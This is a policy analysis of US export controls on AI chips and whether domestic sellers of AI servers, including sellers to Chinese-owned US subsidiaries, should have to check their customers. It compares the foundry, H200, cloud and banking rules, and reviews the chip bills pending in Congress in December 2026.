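The best available figures come from a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group. According to Rogelberg, the report estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. It attributes most of this to ByteDance, and projects that the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026.

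The range around that figure is 10,000 to 200,000. Rogelberg doesn't report the calculation behind these results, but a range this wide suggests the researchers had little direct evidence of what ByteDance rents. "Equivalent" means they converted computing power into Blackwells, so ByteDance may be using a larger number of older chips.

If the central estimate is right, ByteDance rents more computing power in the United States than through any single foreign deal with a public chip count. The table treats every chip as a B200. The figure for Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, comes from Tan, who puts that deal at $1.2 billion.

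| Customer and location | Blackwell chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Does section 744.24 cover the location? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 | Yes |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 | Yes |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 | Yes |
| ByteDance, United States (estimated) | 60,000 | 2.2 billion | 180 | No |

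Even the low end of the range, 10,000 chips, would be 30 times the threshold. The American share is small only compared with what Chinese companies rent elsewhere. If 60,000 chips make up most of the 13 percent, the total is at least 460,000, assuming both figures are from the same date.

Rogelberg also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects China's investment in using US data-centre computing to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate. At the price of ByteDance's planned servers in Malaysia, about $70,000 a chip, 60,000 chips would cost a little over $4 billion and 200,000 about $14 billion. SemiAnalysis may also be counting buildings, power or several years of rent, or the Center may have missed some customers.

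Neither figure shows what the chips are used for. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg points out that some of the rented chips may not serve Chinese AI laboratories. A chip that recommends videos to American users is of little interest to the Chinese military, but the same chip could train a language model the following week, and people outside ByteDance and its cloud provider might not know.

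The estimate also mainly covers rentals. Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies such as RiCloud own in US data centres, and sellers do not have to report the number.

### Is use on American soil safer?

Supporters of cloud controls think it makes no sense for the government to stop ByteDance from buying a Blackwell chip for a data centre in China but let it use the same chip over a network. Tan, who sets out the arguments on both sides, explains that physical possession matters for some purposes, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, but that a rented chip is good enough for training leading models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. The chip's location therefore hardly matters if the controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

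Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He agrees with the critics on this, but not on what to do about it. He also denied that remote access had been a loophole, calling it "a feature of the last policy".

The history partly supports Huang. BIS confirmed in 2014 that its rules did not cover computing services, and it kept that position in 2023 after being warned about this problem. Tan notes that the Biden administration chose not to attach conditions on remote use to its export licences for chips, and thinks such restraint may have had a strategic purpose. But the administration also took limited steps against cloud access in the AI Diffusion Rule, and officials can leave a gap open because closing it is difficult or unpopular. The record shows that the government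 knew about remote access and tolerated it, but is weaker evidence that anyone designed the policy to allow it. Huang also has a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia profits whether Chinese companies buy its chips or rent them.

The main argument for allowing use in the United States is that the government can monitor it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. They might therefore learn from a large training run in Virginia what a Chinese laboratory is building and how good it is, which would be much harder to discover if the chips were in Shenzhen.

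It is uncertain how much American intelligence would learn. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although Tan writes that they have the technical means. They are also not generally required to identify their foreign customers, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule but never put it into force. Chinese companies also know about the surveillance, and Tan thinks this is probably why they prefer to rent in other countries. If so, the work that American intelligence would most like to see is the least likely to be done in the United States. The surveillance argument is weaker still for servers that a Chinese-owned subsidiary runs itself, because the subsidiary does not go through an American provider.

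Another argument for tolerating rentals is that they give the United States leverage. If Chinese companies come to depend on rented chips, the United States can threaten to cut them off, and the threat would carry some weight in a crisis. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever the United States can pull only once, because China would respond by speeding up its own chip production. China might also retaliate, as it did with rare earths after BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule.

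Cutting off a Chinese company's access to chips would be easier in Virginia than in Jakarta, where BIS has to act by restricting future chip shipments. A US provider can end a customer's access within minutes if its contract allows. If the provider refused, the government would need a legal basis to compel it, most likely sanctions, since BIS has no clear power over the service. The customer would keep any model it had already trained and copied to China, but losing access would limit its later work, which matters for a competitor that needs more computing power every year.

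On balance, a chip that ByteDance rents in Virginia is less dangerous to the United States than one it rents in Malaysia, and much less dangerous than one in China, because American officials have more ways to observe it and shut it off. This difference matters only if officials use those powers, and so far there is no public evidence that they do so systematically. Without monitoring, ByteDance gets nearly the same benefit from the chip in all three places.

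The November rule may soon make this question more pressing. Six months before the rule came out, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. After 17 February 2027, a company that has lost its capacity in Malaysia could look for a licensed data centre elsewhere, settle for Chinese chips, or move its work to Virginia and accept the risk of surveillance.

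## Where does the law already require sellers to check their customers?

No general US rule requires a chip seller to identify a domestic customer before delivering an AI server. By contrast, foundries must vet many of the chip designers they work for, exporters of H200s to China must collect details about the recipient's users, and banks must identify everyone who opens an account. The Commerce Department also proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but never put the proposal into force. Many of these checks could be applied to domestic server sales, but the foundry and H200 rules depend on the export licence, which a domestic sale never involves.

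### Foundries and the designers they work for

Foundries have often had to trust designers about what a chip can do. In one case, chips that TSMC made for the Chinese company Sophgo turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee puts the number of chips at "potentially millions".

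BIS had already tried relying on warning signs. In October 2023 it told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits. A customer could order a piece of silicon with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from analysing the design files that might have revealed this.

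The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 therefore reversed the starting point. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, BIS presumes that it is an advanced AI chip for data centres. This includes the processors in most new phones. The company must then treat the chip as an AI chip for licensing purposes, unless one of the following is true:

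- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. An authorised designer is based in Taiwan or one of a list of trusted countries, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agrees to give the foundry information about itself.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H200 has about 80 billion.)
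- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same assurance.

For authorised designers, the foundry must complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are simple, such as whether the company lacks a website or is paying more than the market price. One asks whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it has a red flag and must investigate before going ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the form, the designer's name and address, and the products and quantities sold. BIS gave this job to the foundries because many companies design such chips but only a few can make them.

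The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the rule twice in 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026, about eight months longer than before, to apply for approved status. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

The November rule then narrowed the two routes that rely on counting transistors. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that these routes are now closed to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in the five countries BIS added to its licensing list, such as Singapore and Malaysia. That leaves the designer's own status as the only way to overcome the presumption. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into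 parts that each stay under the limit. The six South Korean companies on the packaging list may also lose business, since smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these routes.

It is hard to say how well the rule has worked, partly because for much of its existence companies could doubt that it applied. The foundry rule required companies to treat an unverified chip as an AI chip, but a separate rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere. After Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a licence to ship an unverified chip to a designer in Singapore, and so had little reason to verify it.

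The reporter Alexandra Alper writes that the administration said it would not enforce another regulation, to which the foundry rule refers. Tom's Hardware reports that the announcement concerned the foundry rule itself. Alper's account fits the record better, because BIS extended a deadline in the foundry rule and later tightened the rule, which it is unlikely to have done if it had abandoned it.

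In June 2026 two senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules to stop foundries from making AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). In August, Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS whether companies' failure to observe the rule had led to any diversion. BIS does not appear to have answered publicly, and it has not published the foundries' quarterly reports.

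Like the rest of the chip controls, the presumption does not apply to sales within the United States. If a foundry in Arizona made a chip for a designer in Texas and delivered it there, the foundry would not have to overcome the presumption.

### Exporters of H200s to China

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips gives exporters a reason to collect information. BIS will consider an application to send the chips to China case by case if the exporter supplies a long list of certifications. Otherwise, it presumes that it should refuse the application. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

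The exporter has to describe how the Chinese recipient screens its customers and secures its building. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users that are located or have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The exporter must also confirm that blacklisted companies and military users will not get access. Unless BIS agrees otherwise, the recipient may share model weights trained on the chips only with parties the exporter has disclosed. A Chinese company that trains a model on licensed chips in Shenzhen may therefore face limits on sharing it that would not apply if it had trained the model in Virginia.

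The recipient does most of the screening, which is the rule's weak point. BIS has to rely largely on the operator of a Chinese data centre to find out who is using the chips there. Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but American officials cannot inspect a data centre's customer records in Shenzhen at will.

The laboratory test is more independent. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal and no Chinese parent must test a sample of the chips on US soil. The test only confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. This helps prevent an exporter from shipping a mislabelled Blackwell, but it does not help identify who will use an H200.

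No public figures show how many remote users exporters have disclosed or how many shipments have failed the test. That is unlikely to change soon, because ECRA generally keeps information from licence applications confidential.

### Does a sale to a Chinese-owned company in California count as American?

An exporter that wants case-by-case review must also stay within a volume cap. The H200s exported to China and Macau may have no more than 50 percent of the total computing power of those shipped to "customers in the United States for end-use in the United States". Other qualifying models each have their own cap. The count covers the period from the product's first commercial shipments in the United States to the date of the application.

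The rule has no ownership test for these customers. A server that RiCloud AI bought in San Jose and ran in California would apparently count towards the American total, even though RiCloud's parent is in Shenzhen.

For every two H200s that Chinese-owned companies buy for use in the United States, the cap on H200 exports to China rises by one. Suppose customers in the United States have received 200,000 H200s for use there, so that up to 100,000 can go to China. If Chinese-owned companies bought 10,000 of the 200,000, their purchases account for 5,000 of the chips that can go to China.

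BIS wrote that the conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It could object that counting a chip used by a Shenzhen company in California as American capability defeats that purpose. But in the same rule, BIS asks about the ultimate parents of the remote users and of the testing laboratory. It could have asked the same about customers in the United States, so it probably either chose not to or did not think of it.

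Similarly, an exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States for domestic use. On its face, this condition puts an order from a Chinese group's California subsidiary ahead of one from the group's head office.

The exporter should not count chips that a domestic customer exports. Aivres, for example, buys in California, but a server that it sends to Malaysia is not for end use in the United States. The exporter therefore needs to know what its American customers did with their servers. BIS does not explain how the exporter should find out, or what happens if a customer changes its plans later. If a server maker rather than Nvidia applies for the licence, it may not even know how many H200s other companies have sold.

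Export law does not generally require Nvidia to learn where a domestic customer installs its chips. But if Nvidia wants to sell H200s to China under the cap, it has to give BIS a number that depends on where domestic customers install their chips. Nvidia could base that number on estimates or customers' assurances, and the requirement does not arise if Nvidia never applies to make those sales.

### The cloud proposal

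In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing power. The idea came from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. The Biden administration added a second purpose, finding out when foreigners were training powerful AI models.

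The proposal would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent. The provider would have had to certify its procedures to Commerce once a year and report within 15 days any foreign customer's work that could produce a large AI model capable of helping hackers.

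Providers sell much of their capacity through resellers, so the proposal would have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to stop working with those that did not. A company that broke the rules would have faced penalties under IEEPA, and Commerce could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or customers.

The department took comments until April 2024. Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and the effect on privacy, and warned that foreign customers would go to foreign providers that asked fewer questions. The Biden administration did not finish the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own 2021 order in place. As of early December 2026, there is still no final rule.

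The proposed rule might have missed the Californian subsidiaries of Chinese companies even if Commerce had finished it. It was about foreign customers, and it treated a company incorporated in the United States as American. It also mentioned foreign beneficial owners, so a provider might have had to look beyond where a customer was incorporated, but a beneficial owner in this sense is a person, not a parent company.

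### How banks do it

American banks have to identify every customer, foreign or not, under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments. When a company opens an account, the bank collects its name, address and taxpayer number and checks that the company exists. Since 2018 the bank has also had to identify each person who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one person who runs it. The bank must also have a procedure for refusing or closing accounts when it can't verify the customer.

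The bank then monitors the customer's transactions. If it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, it must report the transaction to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, generally within 30 days. This includes attempted transactions that the bank refused. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for making one.

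A bank that neglects these duties can be punished even if it never meant to help a criminal. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures of this kind and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

Suspicious-activity reporting has had mixed results. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up one by one. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report but almost nothing for reporting too much. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, a median of about 4 percent of members' reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because the institute's members would like to file fewer reports and investigators may search old ones without contacting the bank.

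GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses, compared with less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. A small server reseller might also face higher costs relative to its size than a large one, though it would have far fewer customers to check than a bank.

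To work for chip sales, the bank rules would also need a different definition of ownership. Suppose a Shenzhen group has thousands of shareholders, none owning 25 percent or more, and its Los Angeles subsidiary opens a bank account. The bank could satisfy the ownership rule by recording the name of the subsidiary's Californian manager. A chip seller would need to know that the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, which the bank's form might not show.

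The Treasury has already extended parts of this system from banks to sellers of goods. Dealers in gold and jewels have to run anti-money-laundering programmes because their products are valuable, easy to move and hard to trace, and a $3 million server rack has at least two of those traits.

### Warning signs or facts?

Domestic chip sellers now have a duty similar to the one foundries had before 2025. They must investigate red flags but generally don't have to search for them, which takes little work and spares ordinary customers from questions. For example, a distributor that has sold to the same university for ten years doesn't have to ask for the university's ownership chart.

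A seller can respond only to what it sees, and a distributor that never asks where a server will go will not hear an evasive answer. BIS may find it hard to tell whether the distributor deliberately avoided asking or was simply not curious. Asking can also lose the seller business, because a customer who dislikes the questions can buy from a competitor.

If the law required every seller to collect the same facts before every sale, none would lose business by asking for them. The answers would also reveal warning signs that sellers would otherwise miss. If Janford Realtor had been required to name the data centre where it would install its supercomputers, it would have had to refuse, invent one, or explain why a property company needed them.

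Smugglers would often lie on a form, and the dummy servers and false customer records in the Supermicro case suggest that a determined group can get past much stricter checks. The Sophgo case is more encouraging, because simple checks on the product itself might have exposed the lie. But a server distributor can't rely on a check like counting transistors, because it already knows what the server can do and needs to know what the customer will do with it.

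Even a false answer could help prosecutors later. If the distributor had to pass the answer on to BIS, prosecutors might be able to charge the buyer with making a false statement, and they would have a dated record of what the buyer claimed before the servers disappeared.

A rule can also combine the two kinds of duty. Banks collect basic facts about every customer and investigate further only when something seems wrong. The foundry rule exempts approved designers from most of the checks and requires more information about designers that BIS knows less well.

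### What would work without a licence?

Several features of these models would make sense for a sale between two companies in California. Others would have little effect or no purpose.

| Feature | Found in | Could it apply to a domestic server sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the customer and its ultimate parent | Foundry rule; bank rules for individual owners | Yes |
| Naming the data centre and its main users | H200 rule, in part | Yes, though the answer may change after delivery |
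| Regular reports of buyers and quantities | Foundry rule | Yes |
| Reports of suspicious or refused customers | Bank rules | Yes, preferably with protection from lawsuits |
| Making resellers carry out the same checks | Cloud proposal | Yes |
| A list of trusted companies that need fewer checks | Foundry rule | Yes, as relief from paperwork |
| Presuming that an unverified chip is an AI chip | Foundry rule | No, because the seller already knows that it is one |
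| Laboratory testing | H200 rule | No, for the same reason |
| A cap on volume | H200 rule | Only if the government could refuse sales |
| Limits on passing on trained models | H200 rule | Only through a contract or a new law |

The licence requirement in the chip export rules gives sellers a reason to make the checks. A foundry that can't verify a chip may have to apply for a licence, and an H200 exporter without its certifications will probably be refused one. A distributor in San Jose selling within the United States needs no licence whether it checks or not, so a domestic rule would need its own penalty for skipping the checks, as the bank rules have.

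The licence application also gives officials the information before the chips move. BIS can read the H200 exporter's list of remote users and refuse the licence. If a distributor only had to keep a completed form on file, nobody in government would see it until something had gone wrong. Quarterly reports like the foundries' would be better, but a server sold on the first day of a quarter could be in Shenzhen long before BIS read about it. Banks can tolerate delay more easily because they can often watch an account for months after it opens, while a distributor may never see the server again.

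## Should sellers have to check customers inside the United States?

There is a good case for making sellers check large domestic orders of AI chips, but the benefits would be modest. The checks would catch some careless smugglers and give prosecutors dated evidence against others. They would not stop a well-funded smuggling network, or keep chips from a Chinese-owned company that uses them lawfully. None of the main chip bills before Congress in December 2026 appears to require these checks. Most of them deal with exports, and the one that would matter most to a distributor in California would pay rewards to whistleblowers.

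### The case for a duty

Few people in this debate write specifically about domestic sales. Most of the arguments for requiring sellers to check their customers are about exports, and some apply to domestic sales better than others.

One argument for requiring checks is that sellers can benefit from not asking questions under the current rules. A distributor that asks where the servers will go may get an evasive answer and lose the order to a competitor that doesn't ask. If the law required sellers to ask on a form, BIS would only have to prove that the competitor had no completed form, not what it knew.

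The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's ruling party, made a similar point about exporters in a 2026 report. It argued that many of them do too little due diligence because civil penalties are tightly capped, which leaves them "little incentive" to do more. The caps matter less for AI servers than the committee suggests, since a fine can reach twice the value of the sale. But Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that BIS is reluctant to penalise a company without evidence that it knew of a violation. The law allows BIS to fine an exporter without that evidence, but generally requires it for a domestic seller, so domestic sellers have a stronger incentive not to ask about their customers.

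Another argument for requiring checks is that the domestic seller is often the last American company that deals directly with the buyer and has a reason to cooperate. Once the servers are abroad, investigators may need a foreign government's help even to see them. C4ADS wants companies to verify end users after a sale and to treat compliance as a continuing obligation. The FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, criticises the May 2026 guidance for setting no due diligence requirements for chip producers. It also argues that earlier guidance achieved less because it was not binding.

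The FDD was worried about Chinese subsidiaries in other countries, but its point about voluntary guidance also applies to sales in California. BIS already recommends most of the checks that a domestic duty would require, but sellers can ignore the recommendations.

Requiring only Nvidia to check its customers would do little, because its chips often pass through several companies. In the Janford case, a check on the first buyer would have identified Bitworks, an American reseller with an apparently ordinary business. Only Bitworks dealt with the property company in Tampa. A useful requirement would have to cover resellers as well as manufacturers.

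The third argument is that a signed statement from the buyer would serve as evidence. A smuggler would find it harder to claim that its plans changed after the purchase if it had named a data centre whose operator had never heard of it. The statement would also protect an honest distributor, which could show investigators what it had asked and what the buyer had answered.

### Would smugglers simply lie?

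Critics of such checks can point to plenty of evidence that smugglers would evade them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, warns that shell companies can hide who benefits from H200 exports to China and that buyers can redirect the chips after import. The Select Committee supports stricter controls, but its report finds that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade the checks that foundries have to make. A smuggler in California could hire someone to act as the owner of a new company, rent a little space in a data centre and show the seller a genuine contract for it.

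But all of that costs money and creates witnesses. The Janford scheme involved about $3.89 million, and a convincing data centre contract might have used up much of the profit. The organisers of the much larger alleged Supermicro conspiracy, though, would probably have found a form only a minor nuisance.

A check also achieves more if the seller confirms the buyer's answers independently. A distributor learns very little by filing whatever the buyer writes, but it has a fair chance of catching a lie if it telephones the data centre to ask whether the centre has reserved enough power for 40 servers.

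### Who would pay for the checks?

The cost of checking customers would fall hardest on small resellers, which have no compliance department. Cloud companies objected to the cost of customer checks when Commerce proposed them in 2024, and GAO found that small banks spend a larger share of their budgets on such checks than large banks do. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the checks would cost for domestic chip sales.

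A rough calculation suggests that the burden of checking a customer depends mostly on the size of the order. Suppose a proper check, including a visit to the data centre, costs a reseller $10,000. On an order of 40 servers at $300,000 each, that is less than 0.1 percent of the $12 million price. On an order for a single server it is 3.3 percent, which could wipe out the reseller's profit. This is a reason to require checks only for orders above a certain size.

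Buyers can get around a threshold by splitting their orders. Tang and Tran describe the same problem in controls on cloud computing. Some of the experts they consulted thought that if a customer could divide its work among ten clusters of chips, the government might have to set its threshold ten times lower. That would subject many more ordinary users, including university researchers and startups, to monitoring.

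For servers, the law could require sellers to add up a buyer's orders over a year, including those of its affiliates. This would catch a company that placed ten orders of four servers with one distributor, but not ten shell companies that each bought four servers from a different distributor. No single seller would see that pattern, and only an agency that received reports from all the sellers could detect it.

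### Would a duty discriminate against foreign-owned companies?

A rule that applied only to Chinese-owned buyers would impose delays and suspicion on companies that had done nothing wrong. Chinese citizens living in Florida made a related complaint in 2023, when they sued over a state law restricting their right to buy property. A chip rule would apply to companies rather than individuals, but it could still affect individuals, because a distributor that feared a penalty might turn away any customer whose manager had a Chinese name.

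Sellers would do best to ask every large buyer the same questions. That would be fairer than questioning only Chinese-owned buyers and would probably work better, since most of the domestic buyers in the known smuggling cases had no known Chinese parent company.

Even if sellers asked every customer the same questions, they might still refuse foreign-owned companies because of the answers. Congress could make this less tempting by shielding sellers from penalties if they complete the checks honestly and believe a plausible, verified answer. A distributor would then have less reason to reject a company because its parent was in Shenzhen.

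### Could BIS make use of the reports?

BIS already has more work than it can easily handle. The Select Committee calls export enforcement "under-resourced" and wants Congress to give it more money and staff. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that lawmakers were trying to raise the agency's budget. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to control exports of every kind, which is less than the value of the servers in the EarthMade case alone (more than $300 million).

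Since November 2026, new rules have added to BIS's workload by requiring it to process licence applications for Malaysia and four other countries and decide which foreign data centres may serve Chinese customers. If distributors also sent it thousands of domestic reports, many would go unread.

This is a serious objection to a system that depends on officials reviewing every sale before delivery, but a weaker one to a searchable record of sales. If an informant told BIS in October that a company in Tampa was smuggling chips, an agent could look up what that company had bought since January and from whom. Without the record, the agent would first have to work out which distributors to ask.

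BIS could also limit the number of reports. A few cloud companies buy a large share of the country's AI chips, and a list of trusted buyers could exempt them from most of the paperwork. The agency could then use software to compare the remaining purchases with export filings. If a company bought 50 servers for Virginia and exported 50 computers to Thailand, BIS would have reason to contact it, although the match would not prove a crime.

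### What Congress is considering

Several of the chip bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House published the text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

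| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 | Would it cover a domestic sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations | In the defence bill | No, if the final text keeps the limits in the June version |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block exports of AI chips to China and other adversaries | In the defence bill | No |
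| MATCH Act | Tighten US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote access to chips | Passed by the House | No, but it could cover rentals |
| STOP Shells Act | Apply blacklist restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries | Pending | Probably not |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report export violations | Passed by the Senate | Only if the sale breaks existing law |

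The three bills in the defence package have support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Lawfare. American Compass, a conservative think tank, gives the later votes as 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act and 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. In June, Feith (2026) had told the same committee that recent smuggling cases and loopholes showed a need for "stronger rules, tighter enforcement".

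There is opposition too. An article that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) posted in July describes "significant opposition in the tech industry" to all three. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) expected objections from the White House as well. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that lawmakers should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. ("NDAA" is the usual abbreviation for the defence bill.)

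Most of this debate is about what American companies may sell to China. The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and similar countries for 18 months. The Select Committee wants Congress to add the SCALE Act, which would tie the chips China can import to what Chinese companies can make. Neither the ban nor the import limit would affect deliveries within the United States.

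### Location verification

The Chip Security Act comes closest to tracking chips after a sale. Representative Bill Huizenga's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a regular inspection, a statement by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, a signal from the chip itself, or another equally effective method that Commerce chooses.

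A trusted server at a known location can work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 13,000 kilometres from Virginia, would need at least 130 milliseconds to reply to a server there. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone copies the chip's secret key and replies from another machine.

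Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether this would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account seems plausible because Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can show which country some of its chips are in. In February 2026, the software appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation.

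The experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought early versions of the technology could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Virginia from Shenzhen but not Los Angeles from Tijuana. They saw it mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate, such as those that stop responding.

Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill makes inspections optional and calls them "periodic" rather than random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The original bill (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave Commerce only 180 days and specifically required location verification.

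The June version of the bill would leave out domestic sales. It requires the mechanism only for chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could keep a record of where chips are and who uses them, but it could demand information for that record only about chips in a foreign country or on their way to one. The bill also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips "in the United States". That sentence does not forbid Commerce from acting under another law, but it gives the department no new reason to.

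The act might still affect some domestic buyers indirectly. Nvidia cannot know which chips a customer will later export, so it may find it easier to put the necessary software on every chip. A chip bought in California could then report its position if its owner switched the software on. The June version would not require domestic owners to do that, and a smuggler would have no reason to. But it would give prosecutors an extra charge against anyone who exported a chip without the mechanism.

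### Rentals and subsidiaries

Tang and Tran explain that the Remote Access Security Act would bring some foreign persons' use of chips over a network under ECRA. This could let BIS require a licence before an American cloud provider rented chips in Virginia to a company in Beijing. The experts they consulted thought such controls were "quite doable" for foreign data centres but legally harder for those in the United States, and the bill is partly meant to solve that problem.

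The bill would not cover the sale of a server to a Chinese group's Los Angeles subsidiary. The subsidiary is a US person and could use the server itself. But the group's staff in Beijing are foreign persons, so BIS might be able to require a licence before they logged in. That requirement could matter more than any check at the time of sale, because it would apply to the Chinese parent's own use of the chips.

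The Select Committee thinks BIS can act before the bill passes. It recommends that Congress direct the agency to use its existing powers over US persons to control cloud providers in the United States, and says the bill would make this simpler. But it is doubtful that those powers allow BIS to control every rental to a Chinese company.

According to the Select Committee, the STOP Shells Act would write into law the Commerce Department's rules on majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That should protect the Affiliates Rule from further suspensions, but a sale in California would still not count as an export.

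### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply to domestic sellers without changing what they have to do. It would pay people, including the seller's employees, who give BIS original information that leads to a fine. Senators from both parties sponsored it, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee approved a companion bill on 22 April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), but the full House has apparently not voted on it.

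A whistleblower's reward would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and pay for the programme out of export fines, with no new money from Congress.

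An employee who asks where 40 servers are going, and is told "Don't ask" by a sales manager, currently has little to gain from telling anyone. If whistleblowers received 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fine, the employee could receive between $2.4 million and $7.2 million if the distributor paid $24 million. The manager would then have good reason to be more careful about making the sale and about how to answer the employee.

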